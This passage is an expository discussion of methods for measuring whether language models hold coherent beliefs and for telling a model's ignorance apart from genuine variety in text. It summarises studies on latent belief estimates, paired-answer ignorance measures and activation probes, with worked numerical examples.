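Another approach tests whether a model answers different questions as though from a single belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability, some asking for a decision, and some offering a bet.

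They then looked for a single number *z* per case, between 0 and 1, that would predict all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

*log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z*

Each question has its own constants *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every case. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, for example, a belief of 0.7 gives a 0.84 probability of "yes". The test is whether a *z* estimated from some answers predicts the others. For the most capable models, it accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining answers. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable. The probabilities that capable models stated in words were also fairly good measures of *z*, which supports Wagner and Abend's preference for asking the model.

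All of these models were responding to instructions, so *z* may be the belief of the assistant they were playing. Smolin and Wilder also let models reason, then took several separate answers from the same point in their reasoning. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, which counts against always attributing those beliefs to the underlying model as a whole.

One could adapt the method to a base model by choosing many propositions and measuring the text probability of each after openings by different kinds of author. For each proposition, we would estimate *t* and *f* for each opening from other propositions, then test whether a single *c* in the equation *q = f + c(t − f)* predicts all of its text probabilities. If it did, the model would be behaving as if it had one estimate and adjusted it for the author. But *c* might still measure how widely people accept the proposition,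 so the test would also need propositions on which common opinion is wrong.

### What a second answer reveals

A second answer can help show whether a text probability reflects disagreement among authors or ignorance of what they would say. Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of 0.5 that a document will say the Moon landings happened. The first knows that exactly half of all authors say so. The second has no idea whether the landings happened, and knows only that 77.1% of authors would say so if the landings did happen and 22.9% would if they didn't.

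Both forecasters then read a document that asserts the landings. The first has learned nothing about other authors, so she still gives a probability of 0.5 that the next document will assert them. The second now has a credence of 0.771 that the landings happened. Her probability for the next document therefore rises to 0.771 × 0.771 + 0.229 × 0.229, or about 0.65, which shows that she was unsure whether the landings happened.

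Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They train a network on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which only helps if the student doesn't already know the answer. Their measure of ignorance about an answer *y* is:

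*P(y) × (P(y again, after seeing y) − P(y))*

For the first forecaster, the measure is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or 0. For the second, it is 0.5 × (0.647 − 0.5), or 0.073. The square root of 0.073 is 0.271, which is how far her 0.5 is from the true share of authors, whether that is 0.771 or 0.229. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the measure equals the expected squared error in the network's probability.

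The researchers tested a related measure on a transformer with 19 million parameters, trained from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were all true but varied in wording and content, so an answer could have a low probability just because there were many other ways to reply. To allow for this, they divided each answer's probability by its probability after the network had seen that answer. This ratio identified false answers at least as well as the other methods they tried. The network was neither a chat model nor a typical base model, and ordinary pretraining doesn't supply independent pairs of answers.

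But the method measures ignorance of what people will say. Someone who is certain of the landings and knows that 77.1% of authors assert them also learns nothing from a second document, so her measured ignorance is 0. A network that has only memorised the percentage gets the same score. Johnson and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the source would never produce it. In their experiment the source never produced a false statement, so every false answer counted as a hallucination. A popular myth on the web would not count, because people do write it there.

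Researchers can run a rougher version of the test on existing models by putting a possible answer into the prompt and seeing how strongly it affects the next prediction. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed one such method, iterative prompting, in 2024. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried another on base models in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. In one of their examples, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. They gave the model the text with a possible next token added, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the original text again. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy the suggestion more readily than one that had learned that many continuations were possible.

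To check the results, the researchers used a larger model from the same family. If the small model was unsure of a token and the large one was confident, they counted the small model as ignorant. If both were unsure, they took the uncertainty to be in the text. Given one token of each kind, the test for LLaMA 7B ranked the first kind higher about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 61% for LLaMA 30B. The test failed for the Pythia models, with figures of 53% to 54%.

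Probes trained on LLaMA 7B's activations did better. They ranked the two kinds of token correctly 93% of the time on new Wikipedia articles, with LLaMA 65B as the larger model, and 79% of the time on computer code. Those figures exclude borderline cases; when Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to about 75%. This is good evidence that a base model's activations distinguish ignorance from variety in the text, even where its next-token distributions are equally spread out.

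However, the larger model's confidence is also about text. If the small model can't predict how a popular myth ends and the larger one can, this test counts the small model as ignorant and the larger one as better informed.
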